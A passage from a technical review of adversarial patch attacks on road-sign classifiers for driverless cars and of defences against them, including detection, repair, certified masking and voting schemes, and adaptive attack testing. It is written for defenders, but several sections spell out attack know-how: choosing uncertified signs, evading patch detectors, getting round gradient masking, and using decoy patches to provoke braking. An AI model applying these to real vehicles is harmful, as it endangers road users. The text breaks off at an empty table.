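On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, accuracy was 81.42% when the patch's exact position was known and 75.60% when the network had to find it, so almost all of the loss came from imperfect detection. On aerial photographs, with patches covering 9%, accuracy was 92.9% on clean images, 87.8% when the position was known and 87.5% when the network had to find it. Almost all of this loss came from image content hidden under the patch, which a better detector cannot restore.

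In the stop-sign example, suppose the attacker prints a smooth red and white pattern that resembles the rest of the sign. A network trained on noisy patches does not detect it, so the repaired image is identical to the original. The classifier still gives the wrong label in 54 of the 60 readings, and the car gets no warning. Xu and colleagues show a similar failure, in which the network missed a patch with much the same texture as its background.

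Removing only part of the sticker may not help much either. Jujutsu labelled 41.98% of the attacked ImageNet photographs correctly when it repainted a quarter of the pixels in its box, and 77.47% when it repainted all of them.

Now suppose the program does find the sticker, which sits in the middle of the word "STOP". The sticker covers 2% of the crop, but a box like Jujutsu's covers 20% and could remove most of the letters. The classifier then receives an image of a red octagon with a blank or repainted centre. It might still label the sign "stop", because few other signs have that shape, or it might label it "no entry". If it chooses "no entry", the car misses the stop sign even though the repair removed the whole sticker.

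Speed-limit signs are more vulnerable, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign may differ by only one digit. If the sticker covers that digit, nothing else in the picture shows which one it was. Filling the removed area with grey might at least lower the classifier's confidence, whereas a generator could paint a clear but wrong digit.

Enlarging the repaired region makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely. When Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman enlarged Jujutsu's box from about 12% to 30% of the image, detection of attacked images rose from 91.93% to 99.07%, but accuracy after repair fell from 81.88% to 63.13% and false positives rose from 0.08% to 7.82%. In their video of a printed patch beside a mobile phone, repainting half of the box gave the right label for 95.32% of the attacked frames, and repainting all of it gave 81.87%. A developer therefore has to choose the box size by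 testing on images of the signs the car will meet, at the distances where it has to read them.

A cautious rule allows repair to make the car more careful but never less. If either the original or the repaired image gives the label "stop", the car prepares to stop, and a label from the repaired image can never raise the speed limit. This protects against some wrong repairs but causes some unnecessary braking. It does not help if both images give the wrong label.

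### Changing how the car drives

The car needs a fallback if it cannot rely on the repaired label. The tests of LGS, PatchZero, Jujutsu and PatchBlock all end with a label or a list of detected objects and don't measure what a car does next. The road test by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also ended with a logged alarm, not a safe stop. The fallbacks in the table are therefore proposals for responding to a patch alarm, although vehicles already use some of them for other faults.

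| Fallback | How it could fail | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sign stored in the map | The sign is new, temporary or missing from the map | How often the map is wrong about stop signs, and how quickly it is updated |
| Use another sensor | It detects a sign but cannot read it, or it sees the same sticker | Tests of that sensor on signs with stickers |
| Slow down | The car slows too late, or a vehicle behind hits it | Braking tests at different speeds, in traffic and on wet roads |
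| Hand over to the driver | The driver is not ready, or there is no driver | Tests of how long drivers take to respond correctly |
| Stop | The car stops in a junction or blocks an ambulance | Tests of where the car stops and how it gets moving again |

Good classifier results cannot replace this evidence, because each fallback depends on different parts of the vehicle. Evidence from faults that occur at random places, such as a broken camera, may not apply to patch attacks either, because an attacker can choose a junction where the map is out of date or where stopping is dangerous.

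The map's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose the map is right about 99.5% of stop signs (an illustrative figure). Where it already contains the sign, the car could stop correctly without reading it. The camera matters most at the other 0.5%, where the map cannot serve as a fallback. If the attacker knows which signs are new, they can target those, so the 99.5% figure is almost no evidence of safety under attack.

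Other sensors provide limited help. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that a flat, sign-sized object is present, and perhaps that it has eight sides, but it usually cannot read ordinary print reliably. A second camera can read print, but it also captures the sticker, and its classifier may make the same mistake if it was trained on the same images as the first camera's classifier.

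In the stop-sign example, the 0.7 seconds available for gentle braking is too short for a driver who has not been watching the road to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car would have to start slowing before it asked the driver to take over, so the handover depends on the braking fallback working first.

Even stopping and pulling over can cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. No patch was involved, but the case shows that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can be dangerous if the car has misunderstood its surroundings.

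### Stops provoked by an attacker

A fallback also gives the attacker another target. An attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign needs a sticker that fools the classifier and escapes the patch detector, but a sticker that triggers the detector may be enough to make the car brake. The attacker could copy a well-known patch and put it on a lamp post beside a fast road. If 400 cars with the same detector pass in an hour and 95% of them respond, one sticker makes 380 cars brake unnecessarily.

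People have already exploited cautious behaviour in driverless cars by simpler means. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

A patch on a lamp post could set off an alarm and make the car brake, even if it had no effect on any sign the car needed to read. The usual false-alarm rate does not measure this risk because it covers only clean images, and a detection test would count the alarm as a success. The developer therefore needs a separate test with harmless patches beside the road, to measure how often and how hard the car brakes.

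The detection method affects how easily an attacker can trigger alarms. A detector that responds to texture may raise an alarm at any busy print. The adapted version of Jedi in *SpaNN* raises an alarm only if the label changes after repair, so a busy print that does not affect the label should not trigger it. Checking only cropped signs on the car's route would also exclude most patches on lamp posts, but not stickers on the signs themselves.

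The developer can also limit how the car responds to an alarm, for example by letting a single alarm cause only gentle slowing and requiring more evidence before the car stops in its lane. This reduces the danger when an attacker deliberately triggers an alarm, but it weakens protection when a real sign is under attack.

Cars could also share the locations of alarms so that someone can inspect the sign and remove the sticker. Having cars ignore a location after repeated alarms would be risky, because an attacker could put up a harmless patch until the cars stop responding, then replace it with one that hides the stop sign. A safer rule would have cars keep responding cautiously until a person has checked the sign, although this lets the attacker slow traffic for longer.

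## Patch defences that come with a proof

Smoothing, masking and repainting all depend on finding the patch, and they can fail without warning if they miss it. Certified defences do not need to find it, and for some images they let a developer prove that no patch up to a stated size can cause a misclassification, whatever its pattern or position and however much the attacker knows.

Two kinds of guarantee are common, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define both. Let D(x) be the label that the defended classifier returns for a clean image x with true label y, and A(x) the set of images an attacker can make by adding an allowed patch to x. Certified recovery means that the label stays right:

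D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Certified detection means that the label stays right or the system raises an alarm:

D(x′) = y or alarm(x′) = yes, for every x′ in A(x).

It is easier to prove that a defence will detect a patch, but an attacker can then set off an alarm whenever a car passes. Xiang and colleagues point out that this can leave a driverless vehicle unable to function. In the stop-sign example, certified detection could keep the car from missing the sign without any warning, but it would not prevent an attacker from making the car stop by triggering the alarm.

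### Limiting the influence of one region

Voting defences limit how much any one region of the image can count towards the label. Derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, works like this:

1. The program makes many copies of the image. Each copy shows only a small region, such as a narrow vertical band, and the rest is blank.
2. A classifier labels each copy, which counts as one vote.
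3. The label with the most votes wins.

A patch can only affect the copies in which some of it is visible. Let Δ be the largest number of copies that an allowed patch can affect. In the worst case, the votes from all Δ copies switch from the correct label to its closest rival, and each switch reduces the lead by 2. Therefore, if the correct label leads by more than 2Δ votes, no allowed patch can change the result.

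Suppose a sign image is 32 pixels wide and each copy shows a band 4 pixels wide. One band starts at every column, and bands wrap around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 8 bands and could switch all 8 of their votes, so the lead has to exceed 16. If "stop" gets 25 votes and "speed limit" gets 7, the lead is 18, and "stop" still wins by at least 17 to 15. If the votes are 24 to 8, a patch could force a tie, so the program cannot certify the image.

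The method is slow because every copy needs its own prediction. PatchGuard, which Xiang and others published in 2021, gets its local evidence in a single pass. It uses a network with small receptive fields, meaning each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can therefore corrupt only a limited number of features. Those features could still have extreme values, so PatchGuard masks suspiciously strong features before combining the rest.

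Metzen and Yatsura (2021), two researchers at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, developed BagCert with automated driving in mind. In *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, they argue that an automated vehicle should have a fail-safe component that is fast and provably resistant to patches. They note that a single successful patch could work against a whole fleet of cars with the same perception software.

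BagCert's network gives each region a score of 0 or 1 for every label and adds up the scores, so no region can add more than 1 to a label's total, however extreme its pixels are. Scores that jump from 0 to 1 have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth curve in their place to compute the weight updates. The network can then be trained directly for the lead over other labels that a certificate requires.

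BagCert also uses a tighter test than the 2Δ rule, which assumes that every region under the patch currently supports the correct label. Suppose "stop" leads by 36 points and a patch can affect at most 20 regions. The 2Δ rule requires a lead of more than 40, so it can't certify the image. BagCert checks, for each patch position, whether the lead from the unaffected regions is larger than the number of affected ones. If the affected regions never contribute more than 15 points to the lead, the others contribute at least 21, so BagCert certifies the image. Metzen and Yatsura report that this test typically raises the same network's certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

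On CIFAR-10, which contains no road signs, BagCert had a clean accuracy of 86% and a certified accuracy of 60% against 5 × 5 pixel patches. It certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds. The main weakness of all these methods is that no vote or score is based on the whole object. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of earlier certified defences at about 55%, compared with 80% to 90% for the best ordinary classifiers.

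### Covering every position with masks

PatchCleanser works with any classifier. It doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries a set of masks that together cover every possible position. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each row, Xiang and colleagues calculate the step s between masks and the mask width m as

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Saxena and colleagues used n = 32, p = 5 and k = 6 for traffic signs, which gives s = 5 and m = 9. The masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, and the same positions for the rows make 36 masks in all. A patch on columns 7 to 11, for example, lies completely under the masks on columns 5 to 13. Each mask has more than three times the area of the patch, which is the price of covering every position with only 36 masks.

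The defence then works in two rounds:

1. The program applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, it notes the majority label and examines every mask that led to a different one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classifies the results. If they all have the same label, it returns that label.
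3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier return "speed limit", and only mask 15 covers the whole sticker. In the first round, 34 of the 36 masked images get the label "speed limit", mask 3 gives "no entry" and mask 15 gives "stop". The program tests mask 3 first. Adding mask 15 hides the sticker and changes the label to "stop", so the program rejects "no entry". It then tests mask 15. The sticker stays hidden whichever second mask is added, and every label is "stop", so the program returns "stop" even though only one mask gave that label in the first round.

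#### The proof

The guarantee holds for a clean image x if the classifier F gives the right label under every pair of masks:

F(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for all i and j, including i = j.

Here a mask m is 0 where it hides the image and 1 elsewhere. Now let an attacker add any patch of the allowed size. At least one mask, m*, covers it completely. Once m* is in place, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so every prediction with m* is correct. The program can finish in only three ways:

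- It returns a label on which all first-round masks agree. One of those masks is m*, which gives y, so the label is y.
- It returns a label that passed the second round. The second masks included m*, so at least one of the labels was y. All of them agreed, so the label is y.
- It returns the majority label. If that label were wrong, m* would be one of the masks that disagreed with it, and the program would have tested m* in the second round. All predictions with m* are y, so the program would have returned y at that point. It can therefore reach this step only if the majority label is y.

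The proof uses only the positions of the masks and the classifier's predictions on the clean image. It assumes nothing about what is printed on the patch or what the attacker knows, so developers need not guess which attacks to test. It also holds for any classifier, so they can retrain the network without finding a new proof.

#### The cost of 36 masks

Certifying one image takes 666 predictions, 36 with a single mask and 630 (36 × 35 / 2) with two different masks. Developers can do this in advance on test images. On the road, the program needs only 36 predictions if they are all the same, but each one that differs can require as many as 35 more.

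Xiang and colleagues found that the defence took an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph on one desktop graphics card. In the stop-sign example, the car has about 0.7 seconds before it must start braking gently, which is enough time to read the sign once. The team timed the defence on ordinary test images. An attacked image could take considerably longer, because a patch makes the masked predictions disagree, which triggers the second round. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Running the predictions in parallel on several graphics cards would also save time. The team also describes a variant of the second round whose worst-case running time grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

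#### Masks over the middle of a sign

A mask may hide the only digit that matters on a speed-limit sign, whereas a partly masked dog is usually still recognisable. Saxena and colleagues tested a normally trained sign classifier with a single mask in each position. Its error rate was about 3% with masks at the border, but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre. One wrong answer among the 666 prevents a certificate, which is why the defence certified so few signs. The defence even lowered accuracy under attack slightly, from 76.6% to 74.6% with their larger network.

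Training the classifier on signs covered by two of the defence's own masks solved much of this problem. In half of the cases, one of the two masks came from the central 4 × 4 positions. Certified accuracy rose from under 5% to 53.5% with the small network and 60.0% with the large one. These results come from one training run per network and a test on 2,000 images, so the sampling error on the 60.0% is about 2 percentage points either way, and a second training run might give a somewhat different result.

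It is not clear what the retrained classifier relies on. If two masks hide all the digits, a correct answer must come from something else, possibly the background or the style of the photograph, and such cues might not work on another road. The team does not report how many speed-limit signs the retrained networks certified. A stop sign is an easier case because its outline identifies it even without the letters.

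### One round of masks for certified detection

Certified detection needs only one round of masks. PatchCensor, a defence built for vision transformers, compares the label of the full image with the labels of its masked copies and raises an alarm if any differ. Suppose every masked copy of a clean sign gets the right label. If an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label. A wrong label for the full image therefore differs from that copy's label and triggers the alarm.

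Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give PatchCensor's certified accuracy on German traffic signs as 70.3%. They took this figure from a corrected version of the PatchCensor paper because the published version used the same names for different measures. The corrected version contained two conflicting sets of results for traffic signs, so they had to choose one. When they ran the same kind of check on a newer classifier, they got 74.3%.

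These figures leave out false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm on every image would have perfect certified detection but be useless. The study's "clean accuracy" is the share of clean images that the underlying classifier labels correctly, whether or not an alarm sounds. A correctly labelled clean image raises no alarm exactly when it meets the condition for a certificate, so the false-alarm rate for these images can be calculated from the published figures. With 97.5% clean accuracy and 74.3% certified accuracy, the check would raise an alarm on about 24% of the clean signs that the classifier labels correctly.

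#### HiCert

HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues propose in the same study, can also certify images for which some masked copies get a wrong label, provided the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold τ. The system raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, or if the classifier's confidence in any masked copy's label is below τ.

Suppose τ is 0.8, and the classifier gives a clean speed-limit sign the wrong label, with a confidence of 0.4, when a mask covers the middle of the sign. An attacker then puts a sticker in the area that the mask covers. The mask hides the sticker, so the masked copy still gets the same wrong label with a confidence of 0.4. If the sticker makes the classifier give the full image a different label, the disagreement triggers the alarm. If the sticker makes it give the full image the same wrong label, the alarm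 still triggers because 0.4 is below τ.

HiCert also covers images that the classifier misclassifies before any attack. PatchCensor's guarantee applies only to changes in the label, so with PatchCensor a patch could leave an existing error in place and suppress the alarm that the error would otherwise have triggered.

With τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy on German signs was 91.7%, compared with 74.3% for the simpler check, but it also raised far more false alarms. On ImageNet, the false-alarm rate among correctly classified images rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. For traffic signs, the rate is about 45%. It can again be calculated because the study also tests PatchGuard++, an older detector that certifies an image under the same condition in which HiCert raises no alarm. A car that slowed down at nearly half of all clean signs would be unacceptable, so the 91.7% cannot support a safety claim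 on its own.

#### CrossCert

A defence that recovers labels with masks is hard to combine with an alarm. PatchCleanser corrects a label by finding masks that lead the classifier to different predictions, but a masking detector treats differing predictions as a sign of attack. The detector would therefore raise an alarm almost every time PatchCleanser recovered the right label.

CrossCert, from a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, runs a modified PatchCleanser alongside a voting defence. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the voting defence gives a different label or if PatchCleanser falls back on its first-round majority. If both defences certify the same label for a clean image, no allowed patch can change either defence's label, so the label stays right and no alarm is raised. The team calls this unwavering certification.

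This guarantee is the most useful of the three for a car because it covers both misread signs and provoked stops, but it is also the hardest to achieve. The best results were 44.68% on ImageNet, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 and 78.75% on CIFAR-10. The team did not test road signs.

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

All the certificates so far apply to clean images with known labels. A car would benefit more from checking the image it has just received, which may already contain a sticker.

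Such a check is possible because patching is reversible. If a camera image is a clean image plus one patch, a second patch containing the original pixels, placed over the first, would restore the clean image. So if no single patch can change the output for the camera image, the output must be the same for the clean image.

PatchCleanser's test cannot provide this certificate during a successful attack. On the road, the program doesn't have the true label, so it would have to check whether the classifier gives the same label under every pair of masks as it gives the full image. If a sticker has changed the full image's label to "speed limit", the classifier still outputs "stop" when a mask covers the sticker, so the test fails.

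*MRCert*, from October 2026, solves this by using up to four masks. The program has to allow for the sticker that is already there and for a second, hypothetical patch, and each patch needs two masks. It works through these cases:

1. If no pair of masks changes the label, the program treats the image as clean and returns that label. It issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes the label either.
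2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label. It treats the image as having one patch and returns the label. It issues a certificate if there is a mask after which no three further masks change the label.
3. Otherwise, it looks for two masks after which no two further masks change the label, and returns that label without a certificate. If it finds none, it returns the classifier's original label, also without a certificate.

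The team attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the attacked images that fooled the ordinary classifier. With 32 × 32 patches, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these images in either test. On ImageNette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, MRCert's figures were 88.1% and 80.2%.

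The extra masks hide more of the image and take more time. MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 39.5% with the larger patches, while PatchCURE's was 53.4%. Only 15.6% of the photographs had the strongest guarantee, which ensures in advance that every patched version will get both the right label and a certificate. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. A set of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four masks, about 100 times as many as PatchCleanser needs, so a practical system has to use fewer, larger masks.

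The certificate also holds only if the image contains no more than one patch and that patch does not exceed the assumed size. The car cannot check either condition. Even when both are met, the certificate shows only that a patch did not cause the label. If the classifier would misread the clean sign, the car could receive a certificate for a wrong label.

### Accuracy and speed compared

Xiang and colleagues reported the figures for derandomised smoothing, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser on general photographs, and for BagCert on ImageNet. The times were measured on different computers, and a dash marks a missing time.

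| Defence | Guarantee | Images | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | Recovery | ImageNet | 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | Recovery | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| BagCert | Recovery | ImageNet | 2% | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
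| MRCert | Recovery | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 2,400 ms to certify |
| BagCert | Recovery | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 4 ms to certify |
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | – |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | Recovery | German signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | – |
| PatchCensor | Detection | ImageNet | 2% | 81.8% | 69.4% | – |
| PatchCensor | Detection | German signs | 2% | 97.1% | 70.3% | – |
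| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | Detection | German signs | 2% | 97.5% | 91.7% | – |

PatchCleanser has a large lead over the voting methods in the table partly because its best results use a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Later voting defences also use vision transformers. *MRCert* lists three, with clean accuracies of 69.3% to 71.4% and certified accuracies of 38.3% to 41.4% on ImageNet for patches of the same size. These results are closer to PatchCleanser's but still lower. However, BagCert is 48 times faster than PatchCleanser on ImageNet, so it could process every frame in the stop-sign example, while PatchCleanser could process about one frame in 13.

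### Testing the assumptions against a road

The developer has to choose a maximum patch size, but an attacker can use a larger patch. Xiang and colleagues found that the developer can choose a large maximum, since certified accuracy falls only gradually as the assumed size grows. On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch 32 pixels wide, 46.1% for 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 pixels.

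A real sticker can also touch more pixels than its size suggests. The imaginary attacker's square sticker covers 2% of the crop, or about 4.5 × 4.5 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. If its edges don't line up with the pixel grid, it can touch six columns, one more than a 5 × 5 patch covers, and none of the masks that Saxena and colleagues used fully covers a patch on columns 4 to 9. A sticker turned by 45 degrees can touch eight columns, and camera blur can spread its colours further. To cover these cases, a developer should certify against a patch of at least 8 × 8 pixels. With 36 masks, each mask would then be 12 × 12 pixels, and two of them could hide 28% of the sign.

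Long, thin stickers need non-square masks. Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six shapes to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image's pixels. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone.

An attacker can just as easily break the usual limit of one patch by printing a second sticker. The same proof works for two patches if the developer checks every combination of four masks. On another test with 500 photographs, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of them against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, but splitting them between two patches lowers the certified share by about 17 percentage points.

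The proof also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, which may not be true in a car with a separate detector. The detector chooses the crop from the attacked scene, and a sticker could make it draw a slightly different box around the sign. After resizing, nearly every pixel in the crop would change, and the certificate for the original crop would no longer apply. A developer can test whether stickers move the box, but a proof about the classifier cannot rule it out.

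When a car halves its distance to a sign, a sticker on the sign becomes twice as wide in the camera image and covers four times the area. This matters a lot for a model that takes the full image, but less for a classifier that receives cropped signs, because the sign grows with the sticker. For the full-image model, the maximum patch size must cover the sticker as it appears at the shortest distance at which the car still uses the label, so the masks will be far too large for the small signs in distant frames. A developer could change the mask size with distance, but would then need a reliable distance estimate that the attacker cannot influence.

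Finally, the percentage of images certified can differ from the percentage of approaches protected. Suppose a car takes the most frequent label from five readings. If three of the five clean frames have certificates, no allowed patch can change the result, even if the attacker could change the patch between frames. If 60% of frames were certified independently, this would protect about 68% of approaches. But the frames of one approach show the same sign in the same light, so their certificates may not be independent. The certificates could cover every frame on 60% of approaches and none on the rest, which would protect only 60%. Developers should therefore count certified approaches in continuous video instead of estimating them from separate images.

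### The meaning of a certified accuracy of 60%

BagCert on CIFAR-10 and the retrained sign classifier of Saxena and colleagues both have a certified accuracy of 60.0% against a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. This means that for 60% of clean test images, no such patch can make the defended classifier return a wrong label, so new attack methods cannot lower the figure.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can photograph real signs, run the 666 predictions on each photograph and choose a sign that fails the test. The 60% figure offers no protection to a car approaching that sign, so it does not mean that an attack has a 40% chance of success.

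It also doesn't mean that an attacker can fool the classifier on all of the other 40 images. Zhou and colleagues attacked images that the one-mask detection check could not certify. With patches covering 2% of the image, they fooled the system without raising an alarm on almost all of these images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and on more than a quarter of those from the German traffic signs. There is therefore a real risk that an attacker can fool the classifier on an uncertified sign, but the size of that risk depends on the images and the classifier.

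The car also cannot use this figure to determine which signs are safe, because the proof requires the true label. For the stop-sign example, a developer would need the certified accuracy for stop signs alone, measured on video from the car's camera, with a patch size that allows for rotation and blur.

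## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Many signs get no certificate, and most detection and repair methods come without a proof. In these cases, a developer can only attack the defence and count how often it fails. The count means little unless the testers use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence using knowledge of how it works.

### Why a stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy

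If T is the set of attacks the testers tried, robust accuracy is

R(T) = share of test images x for which F(a(x)) = y for every attack a in T.

Each attack added to T is another condition an image must meet to be counted, so the count can never rise. Measuring accuracy against the best possible attacker would require T to contain every attack in the threat model, so R(T) is an upper bound on that accuracy.

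Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images, and one attack fools images 1 to 3 while another fools images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 70% under the first attack and 60% under the second, but only 40% if the attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. A developer who reports the lowest single result, 60%, therefore overstates the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends combining attacks image by image in this way.

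Two results are comparable only if they count the same images. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) presents a repair method for classifiers and counts only images on which the attack fooled the undefended classifier, so the undefended accuracy is 0% by definition. With the defence, accuracy was 94.4% for patches covering 1% of the image and 96.0% for patches covering 2%. The two patch sizes probably fooled the classifier on different sets of images, so these figures are not good evidence that larger patches do less harm. The count also leaves out any image on which the attack failed against the undefended classifier but an attack on the defended classifier would succeed.

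### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks depend on a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Changing a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Changing it from 0.62 to 0.68 would still change the classifier's input from 0.6 to 0.7. The attack fails even though adversarial examples may exist, which is called gradient masking.

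Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three causes of unreliable gradients. Some defences use operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Some change the image at random, so the gradient from one draw is misleading. Others run such a long chain of computations that the gradient becomes almost zero or enormous.

An attacker can get around all three. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to compute the label, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This is expectation over transformation, the same method that makes stickers work from many viewpoints. If the defence is a long chain of computation, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

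Patch removers often contain steps without a useful gradient, such as the fixed texture threshold in LGS. An ordinary PGD attack on the full system could fail for this reason alone.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. One defence encoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 0.031, but their attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone had 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

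The original results for that defence already contained a clue. Attacks copied from another model had lowered its accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full knowledge had managed only 80%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this among five warning signs:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
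4. Random changes fool the classifier where a gradient-based search finds nothing.
5. A much larger limit on the change does not raise the attack success rate.

For a patch defence, testers can remove the size limit by letting the patch cover the whole crop, which should reduce accuracy to zero. Even if it does, the defence may still have masked gradients.

### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

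By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 such defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. One adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Its developers had stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps. Tiny changes to the image also changed the gradient erratically, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step.

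Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a defence that added random noise to each image and reported an attack if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of a clean image from a different class, which cut detection to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate. An attacker might similarly design a sticker that gives a patch detector scores resembling those for an ordinary sign.

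The findings of Tramèr and colleagues also show the limits of testing with ready-made attacks. Even at their best, attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half of the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claimed robustness of less than about 50%. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. These experiments used faint noise, so their percentages do not apply to stickers, but the same testing errors, such as stopping the search too early, can occur just as easily with patches.

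### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, in 2020 to prevent the common error of testing with a badly tuned attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all of them. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes in square regions and uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it.

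AutoAttack's standard limits apply to changes spread over the whole image, so even the squares in its Square Attack component have to be faint. AutoAttack does not search for the best position for a visible patch or check whether a pattern still works after printing. It is also designed only to change the label, not to avoid triggering a defence's alarm. A developer with a patch defence therefore still has to design an attack against that defence.

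### Recent attacks on patch detectors and removers

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison. It tests patch defences for person detectors against an attacker who knows exactly how each defence works. *Segment and Complete* was easy to bypass, and so was LGS when the attacker favoured smooth patches. Jedi, which detects patches by their disorder, was harder to bypass because making a patch less disordered also weakens the attack. PAD remained largely effective, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, while the sign in the stop-sign example is readable for only about 3 seconds.

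If a classifier's defence assumes that an image contains at most one patch, an attacker who knows this may only need to add a second. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg tested several patch detectors on ImageNet photographs. One of them, Themis, makes this assumption. It correctly classified 97.66% of a set of clean images and images successfully attacked with one patch, but its accuracy fell to 63.90% when the attacks used two patches. The paper's new detector, also called SpaNN, scored about 96.6% in both cases.

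The SpaNN paper also tests patches designed to evade SpaNN, but only in attacks on an object detector. As the attacker put more weight on evading SpaNN, the patches' effect on the object detector declined faster than SpaNN's ability to find them. The same patches lowered the detection rates of Jedi and Themis well below those their developers had reported under adaptive attack. NAPGuard remained effective against most of the patches, but its detection rate dropped sharply against the most evasive ones. These results do not show how SpaNN would perform against an adaptive attack on a sign classifier.

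*IAP* (2025) shows how much the choice of patch matters even without an adaptive attack. The team generated nearly invisible patches using only the classifier, then tested them against six defences, including Jedi, Jujutsu and DIFFender. These patches had high success rates against all six, though they may be too faint to print easily. Brown and colleagues' older type of patch succeeded in 0% to 46.8% of cases, depending on the defence, so a developer who had tested only that type would have badly overestimated some of the defences.

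### Four kinds of defence on OpenPilot and a YOLO detector

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training, image processing, contrastive learning and diffusion as defences on two driving tasks, neither of which is sign classification. One task used a YOLOv8 object detector to find stop signs. The other used the model inside OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to estimate the distance to the car ahead.

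The stop-sign attacks were random noise, FGSM (a one-step gradient attack), Auto-PGD and Eykholt's sticker method. The table shows recall, the percentage of stop signs that the detector found. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar internal features to altered copies of the same image. The team trained a separate contrastive model on each type of attack, so the contrastive learning row gives the range of recall for models trained on attacks other than the one being tested.

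| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
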